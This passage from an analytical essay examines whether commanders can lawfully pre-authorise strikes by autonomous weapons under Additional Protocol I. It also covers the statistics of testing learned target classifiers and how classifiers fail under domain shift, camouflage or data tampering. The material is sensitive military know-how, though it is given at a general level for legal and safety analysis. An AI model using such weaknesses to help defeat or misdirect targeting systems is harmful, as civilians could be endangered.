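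The commanders still differ in what they can truthfully say afterwards. Ramos could say that he had weighed reports about what was in front of his platoon and ordered his men to fire at it. An officer who had launched a munition half an hour earlier could take responsibility just as promptly, but could say only that the strike was one the order allowed.

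## Legal analysis: can a commander meet the duties of attack in advance?

An officer's claim that the order allowed a strike is a legal defence only if the order itself met the duties of attack. Those duties fall on people. Most of them are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, which places several on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On the radar mission, nobody can plan or decide anything after take-off, so the commander must do everything the law requires before then.

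### When the attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but does not say when an attack by a searching weapon starts. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), each time the weapon selects and strikes something counts as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC reasons that only humans can make the legal assessments, and that with these weapons they can do so only before activation. It adds that the CCW's mine protocol applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

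On the ICRC's reading, a commander who activates the weapon must be satisfied that any strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the box and at any time until the mission ends, allowing for changes that a reasonable person could foresee. The commander cannot judge the half-hour mission as a single attack. This legal test is close to the moral standard of standing by every strike that the limits permit.

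### Distinction

The rule of distinction requires the commander to know that anything matching the target profile will be a military objective at the time of the strike. Under the Protocol, an object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An air-defence radar always contributes, by its nature. A hotel contributes only while troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge only when an enemy column is about to cross, which the attacker must infer from the enemy's intentions. A profile written the day before can therefore replace the commander's judgement about radars, but not about hotels or bridges.

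The ICRC adds that objects that are military by nature are easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of an enemy submarine, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature.

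People are the hardest targets to define in advance because their legal status can depend on motive or change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a hypothetical in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand the scene, while a machine might detect one person running towards it and two others with weapons.

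No profile covers such cases, but a commander can keep the weapon away from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can still be used lawfully where there are no civilians. Their examples are an attack on tanks in a remote desert and a launch from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. They compare such a weapon with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile itself was lawful because it was accurate enough to use against troops in open desert. Firing one at a city was unlawful because it was not accurate enough to hit a military target there. When a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, distinction depends entirely on the area setting. The weapon must be able to stay inside its area, and arguably to stop after a fixed time,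 because few places remain empty for long.

Where civilians are present, somebody must decide how much doubt about a person's status is tolerable. Under the Protocol, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher interpret this as forbidding an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They suggest programming the weapon with a threshold of doubt that commanders could adjust before launch.

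However, the amount of doubt that a threshold on the classifier's score allows depends on the traffic. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a classifier accepts 95% of military trucks and 2% of civilian ones as targets. On a road with equal numbers of each, 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02), or about 98%, of the trucks it accepts are military. On a road with fifty civilian trucks for every military one, the share is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 50 × 0.02), or about 49%, so about half the strikes would hit civilian trucks. A commander therefore cannot know how much doubt the threshold allows without knowing the mix of traffic.

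### Proportionality

To judge proportionality, a commander must estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then weigh one against the other. American forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian harm, and Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could carry it out. The procedure is based on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings, and the chance that people are inside. But the result only determines how senior an officer must approve the strike, and that officer still has to weigh the harm against the advantage.

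Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the course of the war. Destroying a command post early in a campaign may justify harm that it would not justify once the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher nevertheless think people could programme a limit on civilian harm for each type of target. They suggest that a limit of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Such limits would have to be either very cautious or adjustable, and they think software might eventually raise them by itself, for example when it detects tanks massed together.

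In the radar example, a ceiling of one civilian death would not prevent an excessive strike, because the munition's radio receiver cannot count people. Suppose the radar in the field stands beside a farm road, and pictures taken just before activation show nobody near it. The commander judges that a strike there would be lawful. In the sixteenth minute, a van with four people in it stops next to the radar, and in the nineteenth the munition destroys both. Suppose also that four civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying this radar. A pilot who saw the van would have had to hold fire, because the Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The munition could not detect the van, so it continued the attack.

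Lawyers would disagree about whether the commander broke the law. Schmitt and Thurnher judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. In their view, if an attacker expects five deaths and the strike unpredictably causes fifteen, there is no breach as long as five would not have been excessive. The ICRC also holds that the commander makes the assessment when activating the weapon, but requires the commander to consider every foreseeable strike, including one with a vehicle beside the radar. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the strike, so a judgement made at launch cannot settle it.

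The treaty's wording favours judging the attack in advance, because it refers to harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated". Human Rights Watch's reading would also create problems for long-range missiles, whose targets can change during the flight. But the duty to cancel an attack means that later facts matter whenever the attacker can learn them, and an autonomous weapon without a radio link removes the person who could have learned them.

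How much this matters depends on the traffic and how much time has passed. Suppose a vehicle stops beside the radar once every two hours on average and stays for the rest of the mission. The chance that at least one has arrived after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/120), which is 4% after five minutes and 22% after thirty. With four civilians in each vehicle, a strike after thirty minutes would kill one civilian on average. A commander who would accept one civilian death to destroy the radar might conclude that the strike is lawful. But no strike would kill exactly one person, since most would kill nobody and about one in five would kill four or more.

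A pilot could fire when the road was clear and wait when it was not, but the advance order covers both cases. If every possible strike must be lawful, as the ICRC holds, the commander cannot use the average to justify strikes made while a van is beside the radar. The commander would have to close the road, shorten the mission or exclude the field. Schmitt and Thurnher do not require every strike to be acceptable, but they too say that a decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since the last human input. A study of when civilians use a road may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

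The expected advantage can also change after launch, and the munition has no information about this either. If the aircraft that needed the cleared path turn back in the tenth minute, destroying the radar gains much less, and even one death might then be excessive.

### Precautions

The law requires only "feasible" precautions, those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Commanders can take many of them while planning, before activating the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher say commanders must use any sensor that would improve identification. If a reconnaissance drone could first narrow down the enemy's position, commanders should send it unless the risk to the drone or the need for it elsewhere is too great.

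The two lawyers also infer a strict rule from the duty to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. A commander may not use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon could achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without serious risk to its operators. In the radar case, a commander who also had a munition with a camera and a working radio link would need a good reason not to use it instead. The same duty can also favour an autonomous weapon, because one with better sensors than the alternatives may endanger fewer civilians.

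As a further precaution, an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The munition was set to choose the stronger signal, so it picked the radar behind the apartment block over the one in the field, where an attack would have endangered civilians less. Whoever approved that rule had made the choice without knowing where the radars would be.

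Settings chosen before an attack cannot fully replace the duty to cancel it, because that duty depends on what becomes apparent during the attack. A short time limit leaves less time for circumstances to change, and an instruction to abort when the signal stops handles one kind of change, but neither detects a new arrival, such as a van.

### Where the critics and the lawyers disagree

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to comply with distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Schmitt and Thurnher, who wrote partly in reply, say this confuses two sets of rules. One set makes some weapons, such as biological ones, unlawful in themselves, even against enemy soldiers. The other governs how people use lawful weapons and forbids, for example, shooting a prisoner with a rifle. In their view, an autonomous weapon would be unlawful in itself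 if, for example, nobody could aim it at a lawful target in any of the circumstances it was built for, or it had effects nobody could control.

They are right about this. Human Rights Watch replied in 2016 mainly with a prediction about how armies would behave. It pointed out that defenders of cluster munitions had also described lawful strikes on lone targets in empty deserts, yet armed forces used the weapons widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That history is a good reason to want a new treaty, but it does not show that existing law already bans every autonomous weapon.

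The main legal disagreement is over whether the weapon must make a reasonable decision at the moment of the strike, as Human Rights Watch holds, or the commander must make one at launch, as Schmitt and Thurnher hold. In one Human Rights Watch example, an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus might drive up. The group concludes that the aircraft could not weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher would look first at the decision of the person who sent it into a city with that task.

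They also disagree about the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties do not cover a case. Human Rights Watch says that existing law does not specifically address these weapons, so the clause applies to them. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that treaties already regulate weapons in such detail that the clause adds little.

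On the facts, the two sides disagree about what machines can perceive. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine without emotions cannot understand human intentions. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that sensors can measure an object's shape, speed and material and intercept its communications, and that armies already shoot at targets beyond visual range without assessing anyone's emotions. They added that seeing a target does not guarantee recognising it. In 1994, American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two American Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

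But the two lawyers concede that machines are unlikely to make the subjective judgements the law requires in the foreseeable future, which is a large part of the critics' case. The lawyers think this matters little, because people make those judgements when they programme and launch the weapon. Machines have become much better at recognising objects since 2013, which weakens some of the critics' factual claims. But even if a weapon could recognise every van perfectly, it would still be unclear who must weigh the harm to a van's passengers against the value of destroying the radar.

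### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, US policy calls for two reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before the armed forces receive it.

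Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and control its effects. They consider the weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack, so the radar munition could pass its review and still be unlawful to launch over a town. A successful review shows that the weapon has some lawful uses, and the commander has to work out whether the planned mission is one of them.

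Learned systems make even this limited check harder, because reviewers cannot read a classifier as they can a signal library. The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can understand, predict or explain its output, and that using it amounts to "blind firing". It has similar doubts about complex swarms that use machine learning, because users could predict their behaviour only as a range of probabilities.

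Gunners know only roughly where a shell will land, so probability alone is not a convincing objection to autonomous weapons. But the spread that engineers measure on a firing range is usually a good guide to the spread in battle, whereas a classifier's error rate can change completely when the surroundings change. A favourable review in one setting may therefore mean little in another.

Updates also complicate legal review, because Schmitt and Thurnher say that any significant modification requires a new one. Retraining a classifier may change which objects it accepts without changing the munition physically, and somebody has to decide whether that change is significant. If the system goes on learning after activation, the weapon that strikes differs somewhat from the one the lawyers reviewed. Schmitt and Thurnher expected reviewers to need more help from engineers but thought the task much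 like reviewing any complicated modern weapon. Their view is more plausible for a Harpy than for a munition with a learned classifier.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

The legal problem of accountability is narrower than the moral responsibility gap, because the law can punish people for recklessness or for failing in a duty. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers into a place where the two are mixed, and so does a commander who orders it. A manifestly unlawful order does not protect the operator, although an operator given only coordinates may not be able to tell that the order is unlawful.

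Developers are much harder to hold to account. Schmitt and Thurnher would hold them criminally liable only if they designed a system specifically to commit war crimes, and Human Rights Watch agrees that criminal liability would require intent or at least foresight. Lawsuits would be expensive, and American law protects contractors who followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the government. Developers therefore face the least legal risk, even though they mostly control the training data and so have the most influence over a learned profile.

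Under Additional Protocol I, the state itself is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if no one is proved to have had a guilty mind. But this obligation is between states, and the families of the people in the van would probably fail if they sued in the attacking state's courts. Human Rights Watch notes that the US government, for example, is presumptively immune from civil suits.

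Most of the argument is about command responsibility. Under this doctrine, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The US Army lawyer Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), proposes to use the doctrine to define meaningful human control. Commanders do not control every trigger pull by their soldiers, but they do control the operation as a whole. A weapon would be under meaningful control if its design let commanders do three things:

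- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and place in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller illustrates this with a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopters might endanger fewer civilians, but the commander may need them to support infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from residents. To use the weapon nearer the towns, the commander would need further controls, such as a human supervisor or zones where it may not fire. If jamming could cut off the supervisor, the commander must be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon should continue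 or stop.

Human Rights Watch objects that command responsibility requires a subordinate who can commit a crime. A crime requires a mental state as well as an act, and a machine has no mental state, so there would be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Even if a court ignored this, the commander might not have known enough about the software to foresee the strike, or might not have been able to stop it in time.

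One reply, which follows from Schmitt and Thurnher's account, is that the machine is a weapon and not a subordinate, so the commander is directly responsible for choosing to use it, and for any crimes by the human crew. Miller also replies to the claim that nobody could be liable for an unforeseeable strike. He compares it with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The first such accident may break no law, but commanders must then report and investigate it. Miller says an unforeseen action is truly unforeseeable only the first time, so a commander who ignores the fault and keeps using the bomb could be criminally liable.

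Despite these replies, the objection still holds in criminal law. If no human committed the underlying crime, prosecutors would need to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, and a careful commander's conduct would not be. The objection weakens Miller's main proposal less, because an army can require the controls needed for responsible command whether or not a court could apply the doctrine to a machine.

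Miller's claim about the first accident is weaker for machine-learning systems. A classifier that mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle in fog may later mistake a crane for one in snow, and it is unclear whether the first error made the second foreseeable. Investigators would have to find out what the two errors had in common. Miller accepts that they will need AI whose decisions people can examine. Without it, he says, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

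### Judgement across the whole engagement

If the law allows commanders to make their judgements early, an army needs to say what counts as an adequate early judgement. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, argues that it does not tell commanders what they must do before activation. Deveraux thinks the debate pays too much attention to what an operator can do after activation. He would count design, planning, the choice of mission and the decision to launch as parts of the loop, so on his account a human is always in it.

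His framework has four parts. Certification would formally qualify operators through coursework and simulated missions. Authority would determine which commanders may release which weapons. A division or a joint task force would control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or battalions would control less controversial ones. Restrictions would include a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets, how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and the reasons for using it. Accountability would require investigations after unintended strikes and perhaps a shared database of accidents, like the one for military aviation. That database would strengthen Miller's argument, because one unit's accident makes a fault foreseeable to other units only if they hear about it.

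Deveraux calls hunting air-defence radars the most straightforward mission for such weapons. His checklist, like Devitt's directive, might have drawn attention to the apartment block. The checklist's limit on time without human contact would also have reduced the chance of a van arriving unseen.

The framework is less convincing where it treats a completed procedure as proof of judgement. Deveraux wants policy to affirm that a trained and certified staff has exercised appropriate judgement once it has planned a legal engagement. But the staff has to establish whether the engagement is legal, and even a qualified staff can complete a checklist without considering each strike that the order allows. For instance, he suggests that autonomous weapons could find enemy command posts by searching for tents that emit strong radio signals. A field hospital or a relief agency's camp might also match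 that profile. Commanders would need to know whether one was in the search area or could be set up there before the mission ended.

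## What training and testing a machine can show

Before a military staff sends a weapon to attack tents that emit strong radio signals, it needs to know how often the weapon would strike a field hospital instead. Nobody can find that out by inspecting a learned classifier, so the weapon has to be tested. Tests can precisely estimate how often a machine errs, but only in conditions like those of the test, and ruling out very rare errors takes a very large number of trials.

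### What a classifier learns

The training program uses a formula called the loss to measure, as a single number, how far a classifier's scores are from the correct labels on its training pictures. The program changes the classifier's internal settings slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers keep some pictures out of training and use a few of them to decide when to stop training and the rest for a final test.

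The loss falls whenever the classifier separates the labels, even if it relies on features unrelated to what a commander wants to hit. Engineers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. If the tanks in the training pictures stand on grass and the trucks on gravel, a classifier that detects grass does as well as one that detects tanks. A final test with pictures from the same collection will not expose the difference.

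Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well networks could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground. The study used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a research benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained on these strips still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another network, given images showing little besides the vehicle, scored 98.5%, so the vehicle provides enough information for recognition. But the 99.1% score does not show how much the first network relied on the vehicle and how much on the ground.

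Researchers first reported this weakness of MSTAR in 2004, and newer data have not removed it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger set of radar images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. With the vehicles blanked out of these images, Shaya's network still scored 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. A second network, which other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

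A classifier can also go wrong when its library has gaps. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network learned 30 vehicle types from two viewing heights and ten more types from only one. When Shaya tested it on those ten types from the second height, which was 45 degrees steeper, it identified 9% of the images correctly and labelled almost 90% as one of the other 30 types. It did better, at 22%, when it had seen no vehicles from that height in training. The network had apparently learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of those 30 types. A user would not notice the errors, because the network did well on the 30 types and gave the rest the name of a known vehicle.

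Some newer detectors accept a description in words, which seems to bring them closer to what the commander intends, but they still depend on training data to connect the words to pixels. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested such detectors on four collections of images taken from above. The detectors did reasonably well on the simplest collection, but their accuracy fell sharply on crowded satellite scenes with objects of very different sizes.

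Training images are especially scarce for military targets. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports that developers often have only small, sensitive collections, because the scenes show rare events or restricted equipment and public sources offer little variety. With so few images, a model is more likely to learn shortcuts. For example, a handful of photographs of one launcher may all come from the same parade, and the model may then rely on the background to identify the launcher.

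### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a munition completes 300 test runs and never selects a wrong object. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. For n above about 30, the limit is very close to 3/n.

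For 300 runs, 3/n is 1%. A munition that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure only about once in twenty attempts, so testers who see such a run can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. To say with the same confidence that it is under 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 runs without a failure. If one of those runs fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the testers can claim only a rate under 1 in 6,300. The crew that has watched fifty strikes on desert radars without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 6%.

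No army fires 30,000 munitions to test one weapon, so most of the trials have to be recordings or simulations. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which follows from the 3/n rule. Cars can keep collecting evidence in ordinary traffic after their release, but weapons have no comparable peacetime service. A weapon's performance in one war may also be a poor guide to its performance in the next.

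The rule also requires independent trials. A drone might take 30,000 pictures on 60 flights, each flight over one vehicle in one place and one kind of light. If the classifier fails on the first picture from a flight, it will probably fail on most of the others, so the evidence is closer to 60 trials than to 30,000. For 60 trials, the rule gives 3/60, or 5%. Shaya avoided splitting images randomly into training and test sets for a related reason. Pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly duplicates, and a random split would put some in each set.

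Testers must also be able to notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. Testers who recorded only whether the radar munition destroyed a radar would count the strike behind the apartment block as a success.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the weapon. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of objects in clear air and on 10% in fog. If 5% of the test takes place in fog, its overall error rate is about 0.6%. In a winter campaign with fog half the time, the same classifier has an error rate of about 5%, roughly eight times the test result, even though the test was accurate for its own conditions.

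Some changes in conditions matter more than others. *ATRNet-STAR* reports tests of ten methods, and the scores below are for SARATR-X, which performed best when training and test conditions matched.

| What differs between training and test | Vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 96.4% |
| Frequency band of the radar | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Height of the view (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 39.9% |
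| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 26.4% |
| Kind of place (trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland) | 19.5% |

The networks in the lower rows had less than half as much training data as the one in the first row. This difference cannot explain much of the fall, because the network in the second row had little more data than they did and still scored 89.2%. In new kinds of place, the best of the ten methods scored only 33.6%.

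Shaya repeated the test in new places with a different network and found nearly the same drop in accuracy, from 96.8% on unseen images of familiar places to 22.8% on images of new ones. Blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy in the new places to 30.8%. The background that had helped the network in familiar places was misleading it in new ones, but removing it left most of the loss. *ATRNet-STAR* points to trees and buildings as a cause, because they can hide part of a vehicle or add their own radar echoes.

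These tests are harder than some military tasks. The network had to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle, and mistaking one make of small truck for another counted as an error. A weapon that only has to separate tanks from everything else might lose less accuracy. But the result applies directly to a commander who moves a weapon from the desert to a town, because that move would change the condition that reduced accuracy most in these experiments.

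Enemies deliberately change the conditions a machine faces, for example by camouflaging their vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under branches, netting or special camouflage sheets. The detector's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. Adding artificial camouflage to the training photographs with image-editing software raised the score to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6.

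The repair worked best for branches and netting, which the editing software could already draw convincingly. It worked for the special sheets only after the researchers gave the software real examples. Developers can prepare a classifier for the camouflage they know about, but an enemy has good reason to use another kind. Stein and colleagues tested only one detector, mostly on close-up pictures in which a person could see the vehicle clearly, so the effect may be larger or smaller at longer range.

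Missing a target can be as serious as striking a wrong one, especially for a weapon that defends against drones. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained detectors on three public collections of heat-camera footage and tested them across the collections. Even the best setup missed more than 40% of the drones. It missed more when the drones were tiny, when buildings cluttered the background, or when drone and background were about equally warm. The choice of training footage mattered more than the size or generation of the detector. The study scored each frame separately. A gun would have many frames in which to detect an approaching drone, but a drone that is hard to see in one frame is often hard to see in the next.

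Unlike bad weather, deliberate deception is not random. A machine may fail in only 1 of 10,000 test situations when nobody has chosen them to defeat it. If an enemy finds a pattern that causes the failure and paints it on every vehicle, the machine may fail against nearly all of those vehicles. An attacker can also alter an object so that the machine classifies it as harmless, make the machine classify a harmless object as a target, or tamper with the training data years earlier. Testers can hire people to try such tricks, but if those people fail, an enemy might still succeed.

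Two opposing systems may also react to each other faster than anyone can follow. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, compares this with trading programs whose interactions have caused sudden losses on stock markets, and argues that such encounters "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". An army can test its machines against each other and against models of the enemy's, but not against the enemy's actual machines, whose software may have changed the week before an encounter.

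The army's own software changes as well. When testers find a fault in an ordinary program, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that engineers cannot do this with a neural network, because they do not know where in its calculation it went wrong. They have to retrain it, and retraining may alter its behaviour on objects unrelated to the fault. The 30,000 clean runs then tested a version that is no longer in service. Engineers can easily replay recorded data through the new version, but they cannot replay live flights, because each decision in flight affects what the sensors receive next.

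### Rare targets and what the limits achieve

Even if a classifier is as accurate in the field as it was in the test, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on the mix of objects it encounters, such as the proportions of military and civilian trucks on a road. That share can be very low when targets are rare. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99% of targets and 99% of other objects, and one in every 1,000 objects in the search area is a target. Among 100,000 objects, it detects 99 of the 100 targets but also raises false alarms for 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

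If the commander sends the same classifier to an area where half the objects are targets, 99% of its alarms are correct, and the difference is due entirely to the change of area.

These figures are the best statistical argument for commander-set limits. A commander who confines the weapon to a valley that holds an enemy column and almost nothing else can increase the share of correct alarms by an amount that engineers would struggle to match. For 99% of its alarms in the first area to be correct, the classifier would have to raise a false alarm for no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless objects. To show this by the 3/n rule, testers would have to run it on 300,000 independent harmless objects without a single false alarm.

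Restricting the munition to a smaller area helps only if targets make up a larger share of the objects there. A shorter mission reduces the number of objects the munition examines, and so the number of false alarms, but it doesn't change the share of alarms that are correct. If the munition examines 1,000 objects in half an hour, it will on average raise ten false alarms and one true one. Limiting it to one strike prevents at least nine of the ten wrong attacks, but if it strikes at the first alarm, that strike will probably be wrong.

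All of this depends on the commander knowing what is in the area. Suppose reconnaissance suggests that half the vehicles in the valley are military, but refugees have since driven in and now only 1 in 100 is. Half of the classifier's alarms are now correct, and its output does not show that anything has changed.

The 99% is also an average over many kinds of object. A false-alarm rate of 1% might mean that the classifier errs occasionally on every kind of object, or that it errs on every combine harvester and nothing else. In the second case, it would be nearly perfect in the mountains but dangerous on farmland at harvest time. A commander can allow for this weakness only if the testers reported results for each kind of object and place.

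### How testers are trying to close the gap

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that only statistical analysis can establish how good such a system is, because the system's own conclusions are statistical. The test cases must therefore be complete and representative of the environment where people will use it. For the radar munition, testers would list the kinds of terrain, radar types, civilian transmitters and sources of interference, estimate how often each combination occurs, and sample test cases accordingly. These estimates are hard to make for a weapon because they describe a future war in a place that may not yet be known.

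Testers can fill some of the gaps with artificial images, which let them change one condition at a time. *Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, with a detector trained on each, so that researchers can measure what happens when only the weather changes. Defence researchers in the Netherlands and Sweden reviewed this approach in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) and found such images useful both for training detectors and for discovering where they fail. But detectors trained on artificial images often do worse on real ones, and the difference could mislead testers as easily as developers. A munition that passes a test in simulated fog may still fail in real fog.

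American procurement rules require each software programme to write a test strategy, but *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds the core documents less detailed on issues specific to AI. These include how to accept a system whose performance varies by chance, how to describe the conditions in which it works, and how to test it when those conditions change. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office covers these issues.

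*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the Pentagon's systems in mind, proposes that developers start with explicit claims about a system, collect evidence for each, from the origin of the training data to security tests, and continue this work after the system enters service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether this approach can support claims about AI agents, a newer kind of software that uses tools, keeps a memory and helps staffs plan and command. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and concluded that the weakest part is the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A programme can complete every required test without justifying any conclusion about how the system will behave in the field.

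Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as those about a mission with firm bounds, provided the methods mature. They also propose that evidence should have expiry conditions and that a named person should be responsible for what remains uncertain. Their study excludes simpler machine-learning systems such as target classifiers, which are easier to test because they have no planning or memory functions. But expiry conditions would suit classifiers well, since their test results could lapse whenever engineers retrain them or the enemy adopts a new camouflage.

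Systems can also handle a change of conditions by detecting it during use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the speed and accuracy of tools that monitor incoming pictures for signs that they no longer resemble the training data. Shaya proposes a simpler check for radar images. Because the viewing angle is always known, the system can compare it with the nearest angle in its library for each type of vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A munition without a radio link cannot refer images to an analyst, but it could abort the strike. Such checks might prevent many errors, but they would not detect an enemy decoy that closely resembles the training pictures.

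DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to measure how well autonomous systems perform in ethically difficult situations, which is harder than measuring recognition. Its ASIMOV programme aims to give military testers a common language for describing both the difficulty and the performance, according to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency selected seven organisations for the research. They are building software that generates many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty, and DARPA describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key facet of the work. The programme produces benchmarks, not weapons. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives its length as 24 months and compares its purpose to the readiness levels that engineers have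 used since the 1970s to grade a technology's maturity.

A benchmark of this kind could show that a machine performs well on an empty road and badly in a crowded market, which would help a commander set limits. It would have the weaknesses of any simulated test, and it would also be difficult to score, because competent lawyers disagree about whether a strike was proportionate. Testers can check whether a classifier identified a truck correctly by looking at the truck, but for proportionality someone has to decide whose answer counts as correct before scoring begins.

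### Certifying the machine instead of controlling it

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor who had flown fighters for the US Navy, proposed in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that good enough tests might replace some of the human control that critics demand. She considers "meaningful human control" ill-defined, and often illusory because people under time pressure overlook information and make fatal mistakes. For example, the American pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994 had full control of their missiles. She would instead require two layers of "meaningful human certification".

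In the strategic layer, senior people would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. In the design layer, the makers and the armed forces would prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it is secure against hacking. The standards would be international. Cummings would also end the American policy that protects weapon manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armed forces would have a duty to use a machine that met the standard.

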